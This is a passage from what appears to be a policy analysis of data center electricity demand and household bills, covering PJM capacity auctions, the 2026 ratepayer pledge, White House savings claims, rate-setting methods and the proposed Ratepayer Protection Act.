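|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | $26 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $246 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $300 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $304 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $297 |

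These auctions have already set the main capacity price through May 2029, so companies that signed the pledge in 2026 can do little about it before then.

Not every household pays the full price. PJM (2026) noted in July that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts for capacity.

### The price cap

The last three auctions all cleared at a price cap that resulted from an agreement between PJM and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. In April 2026, FERC extended the cap and a price floor to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30.

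PJM estimates that without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The total would have been $13.3 billion higher. At $554.72, the 2.5 kW household would pay $506 a year instead of $297. The estimate uses the offers plant owners made under the cap, and PJM doesn't know how they would have bid without it.

PJM acknowledges that a cap can also discourage investment in new plants, but removing the cap in its simulation brought in only 77 MW more. The auction took place about 23 months before the supply year, which is too late to order a large gas turbine and build a plant. A higher price would mostly have gone to existing plants. Even at the capped price, new plants and expansions of existing ones contributed just 525 MW, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought.

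The argument against the cap is stronger for later years, when developers would have time to respond. PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed for 2028/29, its second shortfall in a row. This will leave it with a reserve of 14.7% instead of its 20% target, though that doesn't make blackouts certain.

### What happens if new supply comes late

Suppose PJM's existing customers need 130,000 MW, including reserves. Plants offer exactly that much at $100 per MW-day or less, and another 3,000 MW at $200. New data centers then add 3,000 MW of demand. PJM has to accept the more expensive offers, and the price for all 133,000 MW rises to $200. The existing customers pay:

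$100 × 130,000 MW × 365 days = about $4.7 billion more a year

| What happens | Price per MW-day | Extra cost to existing customers | Extra cost to a 2.5 kW household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new data centers | $100 | none | none |
| Data centers without new supply | $200 | $4.7 billion a year | $91 a year |
| Data centers with 3,000 MW of new supply on time | $100 | none | none |
| The same supply, two years late | $200 for two years, then $100 | $9.5 billion in total | $183 in total |

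The data centers pay $219 million a year for their own capacity at the higher price. Other customers pay an extra $4.7 billion, more than 20 times as much, which goes to the owners of power plants. A tariff that charged the data centers the full $219 million would not reduce that extra cost.

In a real auction, the price rises more gradually, so 1,500 MW of new supply would prevent part of the increase. The 3,000 MW must also be credited capacity, which for a solar farm is much less than its rated output.

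The last row matters most for the pledge because the pledge sets no deadline for new supply. The companies could keep their promise while other customers paid an extra $9.5 billion, which no one would refund when the plants opened.

### How much of the cost data centers caused

The market monitor estimates data centers' effect by recalculating each auction's result without their demand in the forecast and attributing the difference in total payments to them. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July 2026 total. Over four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion, or 46%.

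If a household's supplier buys all its capacity at auction, 38% of the household's $297 yearly cost is about $114, or $9.50 a month. Data centers pay some of the $6.3 billion themselves, so other customers together pay less than the full amount.

The monitor's estimates have fallen with each auction, but the cap limits how far data centers can push up the price. Without it, their effect in the last three auctions would have been larger, so the decline doesn't show that data centers matter less.

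Much of the effect comes from data centers that have not been built. In the auction held in December 2025, speculative forecasts of data center demand raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). That split may depend on the order of the calculation, since prices rise fastest when supply is nearly exhausted, so the group counted last appears to cause most of the increase. The association also claims in its headline that unbuilt data centers are costing customers $47 billion over three years, but that figure seems to be the total cost of capacity for everyone. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) put the three-auction total at $47.2 billion and data centers' share at $23.1 billion.

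If forecasts matter this much, the utilities that signed the pledge could help, even without a new tariff, by reporting only data centers that have signed contracts and posted collateral.

Boswall and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, think prices rose mainly because of how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand, rather than because of data centers. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), they estimate that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells access to its reconstruction and shares the method only with subscribers, so the figure is hard to check.

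PJM's auction data give the argument some support. PJM changed how it credits plants for reliability in 2025/26, the year the price jumped. The plants and other resources offered that year had 11% more rated capacity than the year before, mainly because Dominion's territory had rejoined the auction, but 9% less credited capacity. PJM also recalculated its requirement using the new method, so the drop in credited capacity alone doesn't prove that the change in method raised prices.

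Both sides could be right. Suppose the region is 5,000 MW short, data centers account for 8,000 MW of demand, and a modeling error adds 6,000 MW to the requirement. Removing either the data centers or the error would end the shortage, so one could attribute the whole price increase to either. The monitor's estimates are good evidence that prices would have been much lower without data centers, but not that data centers were the only cause.

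Other explanations concern the lack of new plants. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes its first shortfall to a surge in data center demand and supply chain problems. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because they don't know how much data center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules. Greene and Willey (2026) argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that the market has come to depend too much on short-term prices. A supplier with a long-term contract for capacity would have avoided much of the price increase, which supports their argument.

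### The January 2026 agreement

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed on a statement of principles. According to EPA, it was meant to bring more than $15 billion of new power plants into PJM, limit what existing plants could earn in the capacity market, and make data centers pay for plants built for them, whether or not they used the power. PJM still had to propose the rule changes, and FERC had to approve them.

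Only the limit on payments has clearly taken effect, through FERC's extension of the price cap. The cap expires after the 2029/30 supply year.

New plants have taken longer. FERC approved a temporary fast track for connecting up to ten large projects that have state support, and in June PJM began matching data center companies with developers who could supply them under long-term contracts. The main measure is a one-time "backstop" auction to buy the capacity that PJM's regular auction did not buy.

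The governors wanted the backstop auction by September 2026. PJM first planned it for March 2027, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said she was "a bit perplexed," according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*. PJM then moved the date up to September. On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to start, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months over concerns about cost allocation, collateral, and what happens when a company leaves PJM. Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

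PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October, with bidding to start on 1 March 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) says winning projects could receive contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per MW-day. New plants could therefore earn much more than the $325 existing plants will get in 2028/29.

The auction may be small. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large customers' demand, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW instead of about 6,800 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum price, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year, or $1.9 billion over 15 years. That is far too little to support $15 billion of new plants, although private contracts could add more.

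Lower forecasts help households if they prevent PJM from buying plants nobody needs. But the July auction used the older, higher forecasts, so in the year starting June 2028 customers may pay a price based partly on data centers that utilities no longer expect.

### Who would pay for the backstop

The White House and the governors wanted data center developers to sign contracts for the new supply. PJM's board instead proposed charging utilities and other suppliers, Utility Dive reported in January. This difference has caused much of the trouble since.

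In Joint Consumer Advocates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments*, consumer advocates from several states objected that an early version of PJM's plan could charge suppliers or whole areas for new capacity whether or not they served data centers. The October plan partly addresses this objection. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much large customers' demand is expected to grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. An area with 40% of the expected growth would pay 40% of the cost.

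As with transmission costs, PJM can't decide who pays within each area. In May, its board warned that if states had no rules for assigning the cost to data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned," according to Utility Dive. If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555, the cost would be about $1.4 billion a year. If that were divided among all customers by peak demand, a household with a peak of 2.5 kW would pay about $21 a year. Households in areas with many new data centers would pay more.

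PJM's board had planned to let some cooperatives and city-owned utilities opt out if they could show they had no way to assign the cost properly. The October version removed that option. A cooperative's board may need to set a data center rate before the bills arrive, or its other members will pay part of them.

Bowring does not think this goes far enough. He told Utility Dive that the technology companies cannot keep their pledge under PJM's current rules. He would require data centers to contract for their own new generation. Those that can't would go through a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Their demand would no longer affect the main auction, and other customers would not pay for plants built for data centers that never open.

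"Cannot" may be too strong for a single company that brings enough new capacity before its data center opens. But Bowring is right about the companies as a group, at least for now, because demand is growing faster than anyone is building plants. PJM's backstop fills the gap left by the July auction but doesn't lower the price that auction set. Bowring's plan would also be only a partial fix. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor has said that the effect of existing data centers would remain even if new ones had to bring their own supply.

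The monitor also filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse to connect large customers it did not have enough power to serve. FERC denied it in March, saying it was already dealing with the issues in other cases, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

### Backup generators and flexible use

Data centers can also avoid raising capacity prices by using less power from the grid when supplies are tight. Under the pledge's fifth commitment, companies will make their backup generators available at such times "whenever possible." They could also postpone computing work or move it to another region.

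The potential is large because PJM buys capacity for only the riskiest hours of the year. For 2028/29, it needed about 0.94 MW of credited capacity for each MW of forecast peak demand. If data centers could reliably cut the power they draw from the grid by about 7,300 MW in those hours, that would eliminate the entire 6,831 MW shortfall without any new power plants.

But PJM has to know about the reduction before it holds the auction. If a company starts its generators on a hot afternoon without committing to do so beforehand, it may help prevent a blackout, but PJM has already bought the capacity. The company may also lower its own share of the cost and shift it to other customers. A promise to help "whenever possible" therefore does little in the capacity market until the company makes it a firm commitment.

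One way to do that is to offer the reduction in the auction and get paid for it. So far, the pledge has had no visible effect there. PJM bought 7,017 MW of such commitments from customers of all kinds in July 2026, down from 7,299 MW in December 2025. The companies that signed in March had only four months to prepare offers, so PJM's next auction, scheduled for December, will be a better test.

Another way is to accept service that PJM can interrupt, which FERC told PJM to offer to data centers located next to power plants. These data centers would not pay for generation capacity, because PJM would not have to plan any for them, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. This could shift costs in a different way. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that data centers taking little or no transmission service might contribute too little to the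 grid, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) notes.

PJM wanted to go further and make flexibility a condition for some new data centers. During a shortage, it would have cut power first to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected this requirement on 9 October, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC did accept a definition of large customers and a registry for them, which should help PJM track their demand. The decision leaves it largely to the states to decide whose power to cut, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026).

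A state could write a similar rule for its own data centers, but it would risk losing projects while the whole region shared the benefit of lower prices. That is a good reason for a regional rule, but FERC's decision makes one harder to adopt.

Air permits limit how much backup generators can run. Most of them burn diesel, and regulators usually allow them on the assumption that they will rarely run. Federal rules don't limit their hours in a true emergency, such as a blackout at the site, but generally allow no more than 100 hours a year for testing, maintenance and certain other purposes. State and local permits can be stricter. A hundred hours would cover many short summer peaks, but a four-day winter storm could use up 96 of them. A company can install cleaner generators or batteries, but these cost more.

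The federal government can override some of these limits for a short time. On 1 September 2026, a Department of Energy order let PJM require backup generators to run as a last resort, in or just before the most serious level of grid emergency. The order lasted a week, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM cannot plan its capacity around such orders because it has to apply for them when an emergency is already close.

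### Texas and regions without a capacity market

Most of Texas has no capacity market. Power plants there earn money mainly by selling electricity, and the wholesale price can rise to $5,000 per MWh when supplies are tight. New data centers can therefore raise everyday prices and increase the number of hours with extreme prices. Twenty hours at $5,000 would add about $250 to the cost of supplying a household that uses 2.5 kW, not far below the $297 yearly capacity cost in PJM. In a year without shortages, a Texas household would pay neither the shortage cost nor a capacity cost. Many Texans have fixed-price plans, so they would see the increase only when they renewed.

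New supply that arrives on time protects households in Texas as it does in PJM. Flexibility may be even more valuable, because cutting demand during a few hours can prevent extreme prices directly, without a commitment years ahead. A 2025 state law requires many new large customers to cut their use or switch to backup power in a grid emergency. That should help prevent blackouts, but prices may already have been very high for hours by the time an emergency begins.

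Texas regulators have also tried to screen out speculative projects. In March 2026, they proposed minimum standards that a data center must meet before the grid operator studies its connection, according to Perkins Coie. The same proposal would lower connection fees for large customers, which could encourage more of them to apply.

In the Southeast and much of the West, utilities own most of their power plants or buy power under long-term contracts, with no regional capacity auction. A data center's effect on prices stays mostly within one utility's territory, where a single commission can deal with it. Georgia Power, for example, froze its rates through 2028 and said that growth from data centers and manufacturers would lower household bills by $102 a year in 2029, Latitude Media reported. The freeze followed six rate increases in about three years. A New Jersey utility that owns no power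 plants could not make the same promise about the generation part of its customers' bills, even if every data center in the state paid its full costs.

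## Testing whether household bills have been protected

Georgia Power promised that data centers would save a household $102 in 2029. To check this, the household would have to compare what it paid for electricity that year with an estimate of what it would have paid without the data centers.

### The bill without data centers

The effect of data centers on a household's monthly bill is the actual bill minus an estimate of what that month's bill would have been if the region had no data centers. The invented figures below show how far this effect can differ from the change the household sees in its bill.

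| Monthly bill | Without data centers | With data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting bill in 2025 | $135 | $135 |
| Higher natural gas prices | +$6 | +$6 |
| Storm repairs | +$3 | +$3 |
| Replacing old poles and wires | +$5 | +$5 |
| Plants and lines built for data centers | – | +$8 |
| Higher wholesale prices due to data centers | – | +$4 |
| Data centers' payments | – | −$10 |
| Bill in 2028 | $149 | $151 |

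The household's bill goes up by $16, but data centers account for only $2 of that.

A falling bill can be just as misleading. If cheaper gas had taken $20 off the monthly bill instead of adding $6, the household would pay $125 in 2028, $10 less than in 2025, but $2 of that would still be due to data centers.

An analyst filling in the three data center rows for a real utility needs to know which plants and lines the utility would have built without the data centers, what wholesale power would have cost, and how regulators would have divided the total among customers. Utilities can answer the first question by running their planning models with and without the data centers. PJM's market monitor similarly recalculates capacity auctions without data center demand. Both methods depend on forecasts of what everyone else would have done.

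An easier method is to compare two similar utilities. Suppose the household price rises from 15 to 17 cents per kWh at a utility with many new data centers, and from 14.5 to 16 cents at a neighbor with none. The first price rose by half a cent more, or $4.50 a month for a household using 900 kWh. But if both utilities buy from the same market, the data centers may also have raised the neighbor's price. If this market effect added 0.3 cents to both prices, the data centers' full effect at the first utility is 0.8 cents, or $7.20 a month, and the comparison misses more than a third of it.

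Crediting the pledge with a saving also requires comparing the rate a company accepted with the rate it would have accepted without signing. A data center can lower bills even in a state where the pledge changed nothing, because the company might have accepted the same rate anyway.

### Fuel, storms and aging equipment

Other changes in a bill are often larger than the effect an analyst is trying to find. In the worked example in the first section, one large data center changed a household's monthly bill by −$2.27 to +$11.23. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for several other causes. The last column converts them to a household using 900 kWh a month.

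| Cause | Effect on price per kWh | Monthly effect at 900 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane damage at three Florida utilities, approved for 12 to 18 months | 1.2 to 3.2 cents | $10.80 to $28.80 |
| Growth in the storm charge at Maine's largest utility, late 2020 to late 2024 | about 1.7 cents | $15.30 |
| Natural gas prices in the ten most exposed states, 2021 to 2023 | 0.9 cents on average | $8.10 |

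Wildfire costs made up 1.7% of the revenue that California's three large shareholder-owned utilities could collect in 2019, and 17% by June 2024. An analyst who compared California with a state that had no wildfires and attributed the difference in bills to data centers would be badly wrong.

The cost of replacing aging equipment is harder to separate from the cost of serving data centers because a utility may replace an old line and enlarge it for a data center in the same project. Interest rates also affect bills, and Rhodium Group lists low rates, along with flat demand, among the reasons electricity stayed cheap before 2020. Total electricity sales barely changed from 2010 through 2020 while the economy grew by 42%. Borrowing has since become more expensive and demand has started to grow, so a simple before-and-after comparison of bills would reflect both changes.

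Utilities also recover some costs almost immediately and others over decades, and may hold some in special accounts for years until a rate case, according to Wiser and colleagues. A storm in 2024 could therefore raise bills in 2026, just as a new data center opens.

Data centers burn gas, either directly or through the power plants that supply them, so they may affect gas prices even though those prices depend on a national market. Rissman and Gimon (2026), in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, argue that data centers with their own gas plants will increase energy costs for homes and businesses. If they are right, a study that treats the whole rise in gas prices as unrelated to data centers will understate what data centers cost households.

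### What has happened so far

The most detailed statistical study of why electricity prices rose much faster in some states than in others is still the one by Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They calculated the inflation-adjusted change in the average price between 2019 and 2024 for each of the 48 contiguous states. They then used a regression to estimate the separate effects of several factors, including growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements, exposure to gas prices and major power outages, with an additional adjustment for California.

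States where sales grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. On average, a 10% increase in sales was associated with a price reduction of 0.6 cents per kWh, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. The researchers repeated the analysis for four earlier, overlapping five-year periods. Sales growth was associated with lower prices in all of them, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

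They attribute much of the recent increase in utilities' costs to repairing and replacing the existing grid. A state with growing sales could spread that cost over more kWh. The model fits the data well for a simple one, predicting the price change to within half a cent in 38 of the 48 states.

This is fairly good evidence that growing demand did not raise average prices in most states before 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about households. When the researchers looked at residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Commercial customers had led the growth in sales, and the researchers think regulators have tended to divide costs in ways that favor large customers. Because the pledge is about household bills, the residential result matters more here than the result for average prices.

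The study also measures growth in all electricity sales, without separating data centers from factories or electric cars. It is uncertain, too, whether sales growth affects prices or prices affect sales growth. Wiser and colleagues reason that it should mostly be the former, because customers change their electricity use only a little when prices change. That is plausible for existing customers, but a company choosing where to build may look for a state with spare power plants and stable prices. This would produce the same pattern even if its data center did nothing to lower prices.

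Later work has mostly had similar findings. In March 2026, Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group again linked shrinking sales to larger price increases. In June, R Street Institute's *Growing Electricity Use Lowers Rates—Until It Doesn't* reported that rates had mostly risen more slowly in states where electricity use was growing fastest, though, as the title suggests, the institute does not assume this will last.

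The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, found no significant correlation between data centers and electricity prices. This is evidence against data centers explaining most of the price differences between states, but they could still have a smaller effect. A statistical test could easily miss an effect of $2 or $3 a month, because there are only about 50 states to compare and storms and fuel prices move monthly bills by $10 or more.

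The energy consultancy E3 is also cautious about blaming data centers. Its *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) calls the relationship between growing demand and retail rates complex, and lists power plant closures, market design and the cost of complying with state policies among the other influences. In a second paper, published in June, E3 (2026) objected that many headlines about rising bills do not separate these wider trends from the added effect of large new customers.

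Lawyers who have read the rate cases are more suspicious. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, reviewed nearly 50 state commission proceedings about data centers' rates and concluded that utilities' claims to have isolated data center costs from other customers deserve skepticism. Regulators face political pressure to approve projects that elected officials have already celebrated, and technology companies have repeatedly told them that unfavorable rates could send investment elsewhere. A review like this can show how a cost shift happens in a particular case, but not how much the average household has paid.

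### Forecasts for 2030

The consulting firm ICF estimated that higher demand could raise monthly utility bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to Boak and Daly's report on the July event. That would add about $22 to $58 to the average 2024 monthly bill of $144. At the event, Trump promised that families' electricity bills "will actually come down."

Spread over five years, the 15% increase at the low end of ICF's range is 2.8% a year, not much more than ordinary inflation. The 40% increase at the high end is 7% a year, which would take a growing share of most households' income.

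ICF's forecast is about demand in general, so it doesn't imply that signers will break the pledge. A 20% price increase by 2030 also wouldn't prove ICF right about the cause. The federal energy statistics agency already expects the household price per kWh to rise by almost 9% between 2025 and 2027. If prices kept rising at that pace, they would be about 23% higher by 2030, well within ICF's range, even if storms and old equipment caused most of the increase.

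Other forecasters have focused on what makes prices rise or fall. EPRI (2026) centered its January white paper on this question, noting that retail prices had only kept pace with inflation in most states through 2024 but that more recent increases and rate requests had raised concern. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review published in June by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, concluded that future prices would depend heavily on how well regulators, utilities and companies carried out the measures meant to protect households. It also warned that costs could shift to other customers because companies can build data centers faster than utilities can build plants and lines.

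### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different years. The Berkeley data end in 2024, so they don't include the more than ninefold rise in PJM's capacity price in June 2025. For most of the earlier period, many utilities had spare capacity, and a new customer could help pay for it. ICF's forecast covers years in which utilities will have to build much more. Wiser and colleagues say it is unclear whether the past relationship will hold if demand grows rapidly across the country.

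The result also depends on the area studied. Suppose data centers increase demand by 20% in Virginia, demand stays flat in New Jersey, and the shared market raises prices by one cent per kWh in both states. A comparison of the two states would show no effect from growth, because prices rose equally in both. If Virginia's utilities also spread their fixed costs over the new sales, prices would rise less there than in New Jersey, and growth would appear to lower prices. The market monitor avoids this problem by looking at the whole region, so its attribution of 38% of the July auction's cost to data centers doesn't contradict the Berkeley study.

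State averages can hide differences within a state too. A data center may lower prices at one utility and raise them at another, leaving the average about the same.

Finally, the average price for all customers can fall while the household price rises, as in the first section's worked example. An industry group citing the Berkeley result on average prices and a consumer group pointing to household bills may therefore both be reporting the evidence correctly. Household figures from a single utility are the most relevant for testing the pledge, followed by regional market estimates and then state averages for all customers.

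### The White House's examples of savings

The White House said in July that the pledge was "already delivering real relief" and listed seven examples. Latitude Media found that the deals the White House credited with savings all predated the pledge. Those deals may have saved customers money, but not because of the pledge. The table omits the three examples discussed earlier, which involve NiSource, Meta and Crusoe.

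| Utility | White House claim | When agreed | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTE Energy, Michigan | Agreements with Google and Oracle will save customers billions | Before March 2026 | DTE will delay its next rate request only if both data centers open |
| Georgia Power | Base rates frozen through 2029 and more than $1.7 billion saved | Freeze agreed in July 2025 | Latitude Media reports a freeze through 2028 |
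| Entergy Mississippi | Agreement with Amazon brings roughly $2 billion in benefits | Before March 2026 | White House gives no period for the total |
| Alliant Energy, Wisconsin | Data centers pay all their costs and support a five-year rate freeze | Before March 2026 | White House gives no start date or dollar saving |

The utility DTE forecast that its Google contract would bring $1.7 billion in "affordability benefits" over 20 years, according to Latitude Media. That averages $85 million a year which, split equally among DTE's roughly 2.3 million electricity customers, would be $37 each, or about $3 a month. Savings from Oracle's data center would be extra.

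Michigan regulators have approved nearly $500 million in rate increases for DTE since 2025, and the utility asked for another $500 million in 2026. Rate increases are normally yearly amounts, so together these would cost customers more than ten times the average yearly benefit from Google. DTE's claim could still be true if it would have needed larger increases without the data centers, but its customers would still see much higher bills.

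The $1.7 billion in "affordability benefits" also needs checking. If DTE subtracted the full cost of serving Google from Google's payments, the figure is a saving compared with a future without Google. If DTE counted Google's payments toward the existing grid but left out some new costs, the saving is smaller or may not exist. The calculation behind the contract would show which method DTE used.

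DTE also promised not to file another rate request until at least 2028. The promise depends on both companies getting their data centers running, so customers could lose the protection if construction is delayed. It does not undo the increases already approved or stop the pending one.

**Georgia Power.** The freeze holds rates at a level already raised sharply by six increases, which paid for grid upgrades, new nuclear reactors and high fuel costs. A base-rate freeze also usually excludes fuel and some storm costs, which utilities recover through separate charges, so a household's total bill can still rise.

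The freeze ends in 2028, according to Latitude Media, and the saving of $102 a year per household starts in 2029. Households will pay less than before if Georgia Power takes the $102 off the 2028 bill, but they may pay more and still receive the promised saving if it takes the $102 off a higher bill planned for 2029. The White House's total of $1.7 billion doesn't show which bill the saving is measured against. For roughly 2.4 million households, $102 each would come to about $245 million a year, so the total must cover several years, include savings for businesses, or both.

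**Entergy Mississippi.** The White House includes "full coverage of new transmission and related costs" in the $2 billion of customer benefits. This coverage is a benefit only compared with a future in which Amazon came and other customers paid for the new lines. If Amazon had never come, nobody would have needed them. If Amazon pays $500 million for lines that only it needs and $300 million toward the existing grid, other customers are $300 million better off than they would be without Amazon. A utility that also counted the new lines as a benefit could claim $800 million.

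The missing time period is just as important, because a $2 billion benefit is worth $200 million a year over 10 years but $100 million a year over 20. Customers would also need to know how much of the benefit goes to households and whether Amazon has to pay if it uses less power than planned.

The White House says that data center companies, including QTS, will cover 100% of the energy and infrastructure costs "needed to operate their facilities." That could include shared transmission lines or only the equipment that connects each building. Alliant's five-year rate freeze may be worth more to households, but the White House gives no estimate of how much rates would have risen without it. Alliant also has a utility in Iowa, so the terms need to show which customers the freeze covers. It would also help to know whether Alliant can defer costs during the freeze and collect them from the sixth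 year, because households would then pay those costs later instead of avoiding them.

### What $18.6 billion in rate requests shows

By late July 2026, utilities had asked state regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases that year. Oguinye (2026) reported in *What's the connection between data centers and rising utility bills?* that electric and gas utilities requested nearly $31 billion in 2025, double the $15 billion of 2024. At the pace set through July, the 2026 total would reach about $33 billion, slightly more than in 2025 if both counts cover the same kinds of utilities.

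Commissions often grant less than a utility requests; AES Indiana received about 37% of its request in June. If regulators approved the whole $18.6 billion and customers across the country shared it equally per kWh, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $4 more a month. But only customers of the utilities that requested the increases would pay them, so some households would pay much more and others nothing.

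The total includes storm protection, old equipment and higher fuel costs, so it is not evidence that signers are breaking the pledge. But it does show why the savings claims may not impress households. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that the situation is complicated, but "the rhetoric doesn't always match reality." He said he often sees utilities announce savings from data centers and then file for significant rate increases.

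Some regulators now worry about the number of rate cases. For *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases*, Howland (2026) interviewed Joseph Sullivan, vice chair of Minnesota's utility commission, in November. Sullivan said "filing rate cases right now is really painful," and also worried about overly complex methods of dividing data center costs and about declining public trust in institutions. A pause in rate cases would give households some relief, but it could leave old rates in place after data centers had begun bringing in more money.

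### New costs divided by old sales

In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (2026), Edward Burgess of the consultancy Current Energy Group describes a problem similar to that last one. Rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs, but some utilities, he writes, "lock in" higher rates by combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures.

The invented utility from the first section collected $3.0 billion on sales of 25 million MWh before a data center arrived. Serving the data center adds $300 million in costs and 3.5 million MWh in sales. For simplicity, suppose every customer pays the average price.

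| Figures used to set the rate | Calculation | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Old costs and old sales | $3.0 billion ÷ 25 million MWh | 12.0 cents |
| New costs and new sales | $3.3 billion ÷ 28.5 million MWh | 11.6 cents |
| New costs and old sales | $3.3 billion ÷ 25 million MWh | 13.2 cents |

The price falls if it is calculated from costs and sales for the same period. If new costs are divided by old sales, it rises to 13.2 cents per kWh, and a household using 900 kWh a month pays about $14.60 a month more than it should. Selling 28.5 million MWh at that price brings the utility almost $3.8 billion, about $460 million more than its costs. Unless the commission has a way to return the difference, shareholders can keep it until the next rate case.

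Utilities have a reasonable argument for some caution, because they have to spend money on plants and lines before a data center opens, and it may open late or use less power than planned. If the utility above set its price at 11.6 cents and the new sales never came, it would collect only $2.9 billion against $3.3 billion in spending. It could reduce that shortfall of about $400 million somewhat by buying less fuel.

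But that uncertainty does not justify ignoring the new sales. A commission could use costs and sales from the same year, count at least the minimum charge the data center owes whether or not it uses the power, and then refund or collect any difference once actual sales are known. Burgess thinks that when revenue is growing quickly, regulators should go further and make utilities absorb more of the initial cost and risk.

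AES Indiana could similarly collect too much if Google's payments start while the June rates are in force, unless the commission adjusts those rates or the contract requires AES Indiana to pass the money on.

### A checklist for one utility

The documents below would let an outsider test whether a utility is keeping the pledge. For a shareholder-owned utility, many of them should be in the state commission's case files. Members of a cooperative or customers of a publicly owned utility may have to ask its board for them. The resource plan comes closest to a direct test, because it can show the utility's costs with and without data centers.

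| Document | What to find | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff or contract | Minimum charge, length, exit fee and collateral | Minimum payments do not cover the equipment built for the customer |
| Cost-of-service study | Yearly cost of serving data centers and revenue from them | Revenue is below cost |
| Resource plan | Total cost with and without data centers | The extra cost is higher than what data centers will pay |
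| List of transmission projects | Reason for each upgrade and who pays | "Load growth" is the only reason given |
| Rate case filing | Years used for costs and for sales | Costs are more recent than sales |
| Annual earnings report | Actual return compared with the allowed return | Profits exceed the allowed return and customers get no refund |
| Power purchase records | Share of households' power bought at market prices | A large share comes from a market where data centers are raising prices |
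| Household bills before and after | Changes in base rates, fuel, storm and other charges | Surcharges rise while the utility advertises a freeze |

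## Making the promise binding

Someone who learns from those documents that households are paying for a data center cannot use the pledge to stop this, because the pledge has no penalty. Lawmakers have therefore tried to write its principle into law. In September 2026 the Senate blocked the bill closest to the pledge, the Ratepayer Protection Act. On 3 December Trump signed a much broader law on energy permits that also deals with data centers' costs. States have acted separately, whether or not their governors signed the pledge.

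### What the Ratepayer Protection Act would require

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the House bill, H.R. 9340. Evans told the committee that it "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge," according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The bill would add a standard for large customers to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA).

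The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), defines a large-load customer by three tests. The customer must ask for or sign a power contract after the bill becomes law, its facilities must use electricity mainly for data storage and computing, and their combined peak demand must be at least 100 MW at one site or campus. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, used the same definition in his version, S. 5028, the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026).

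The bill's threshold is high. AEP Ohio and Dominion apply their tariffs starting at 25 MW, and FERC suggested 50 MW for its transmission rules. A developer could not avoid the bill's requirements by splitting one campus into smaller accounts, but the bill would not cover four separate 90 MW sites totaling 360 MW.

For customers above the threshold, the standard requires the utility to design its rate to recover "the full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission or distribution upgrade necessary to serve the customer, even if the customer ends its contract or stops buying power. Before building anything, the utility must also obtain a contribution or a financial guarantee that covers the cost.

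This standard is firmer than the pledge, in which companies promise to pay "adequate" network upgrade costs. But regulators would still have to decide which upgrades are "necessary" for one customer, which is the hardest question about shared lines. The standard also doesn't cover higher market prices, so a data center could meet it and still raise bills across PJM. A customer that pays only its incremental cost leaves everyone else's bills unchanged, so households would save money only if regulators charged that customer more.

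### Why a state could say no

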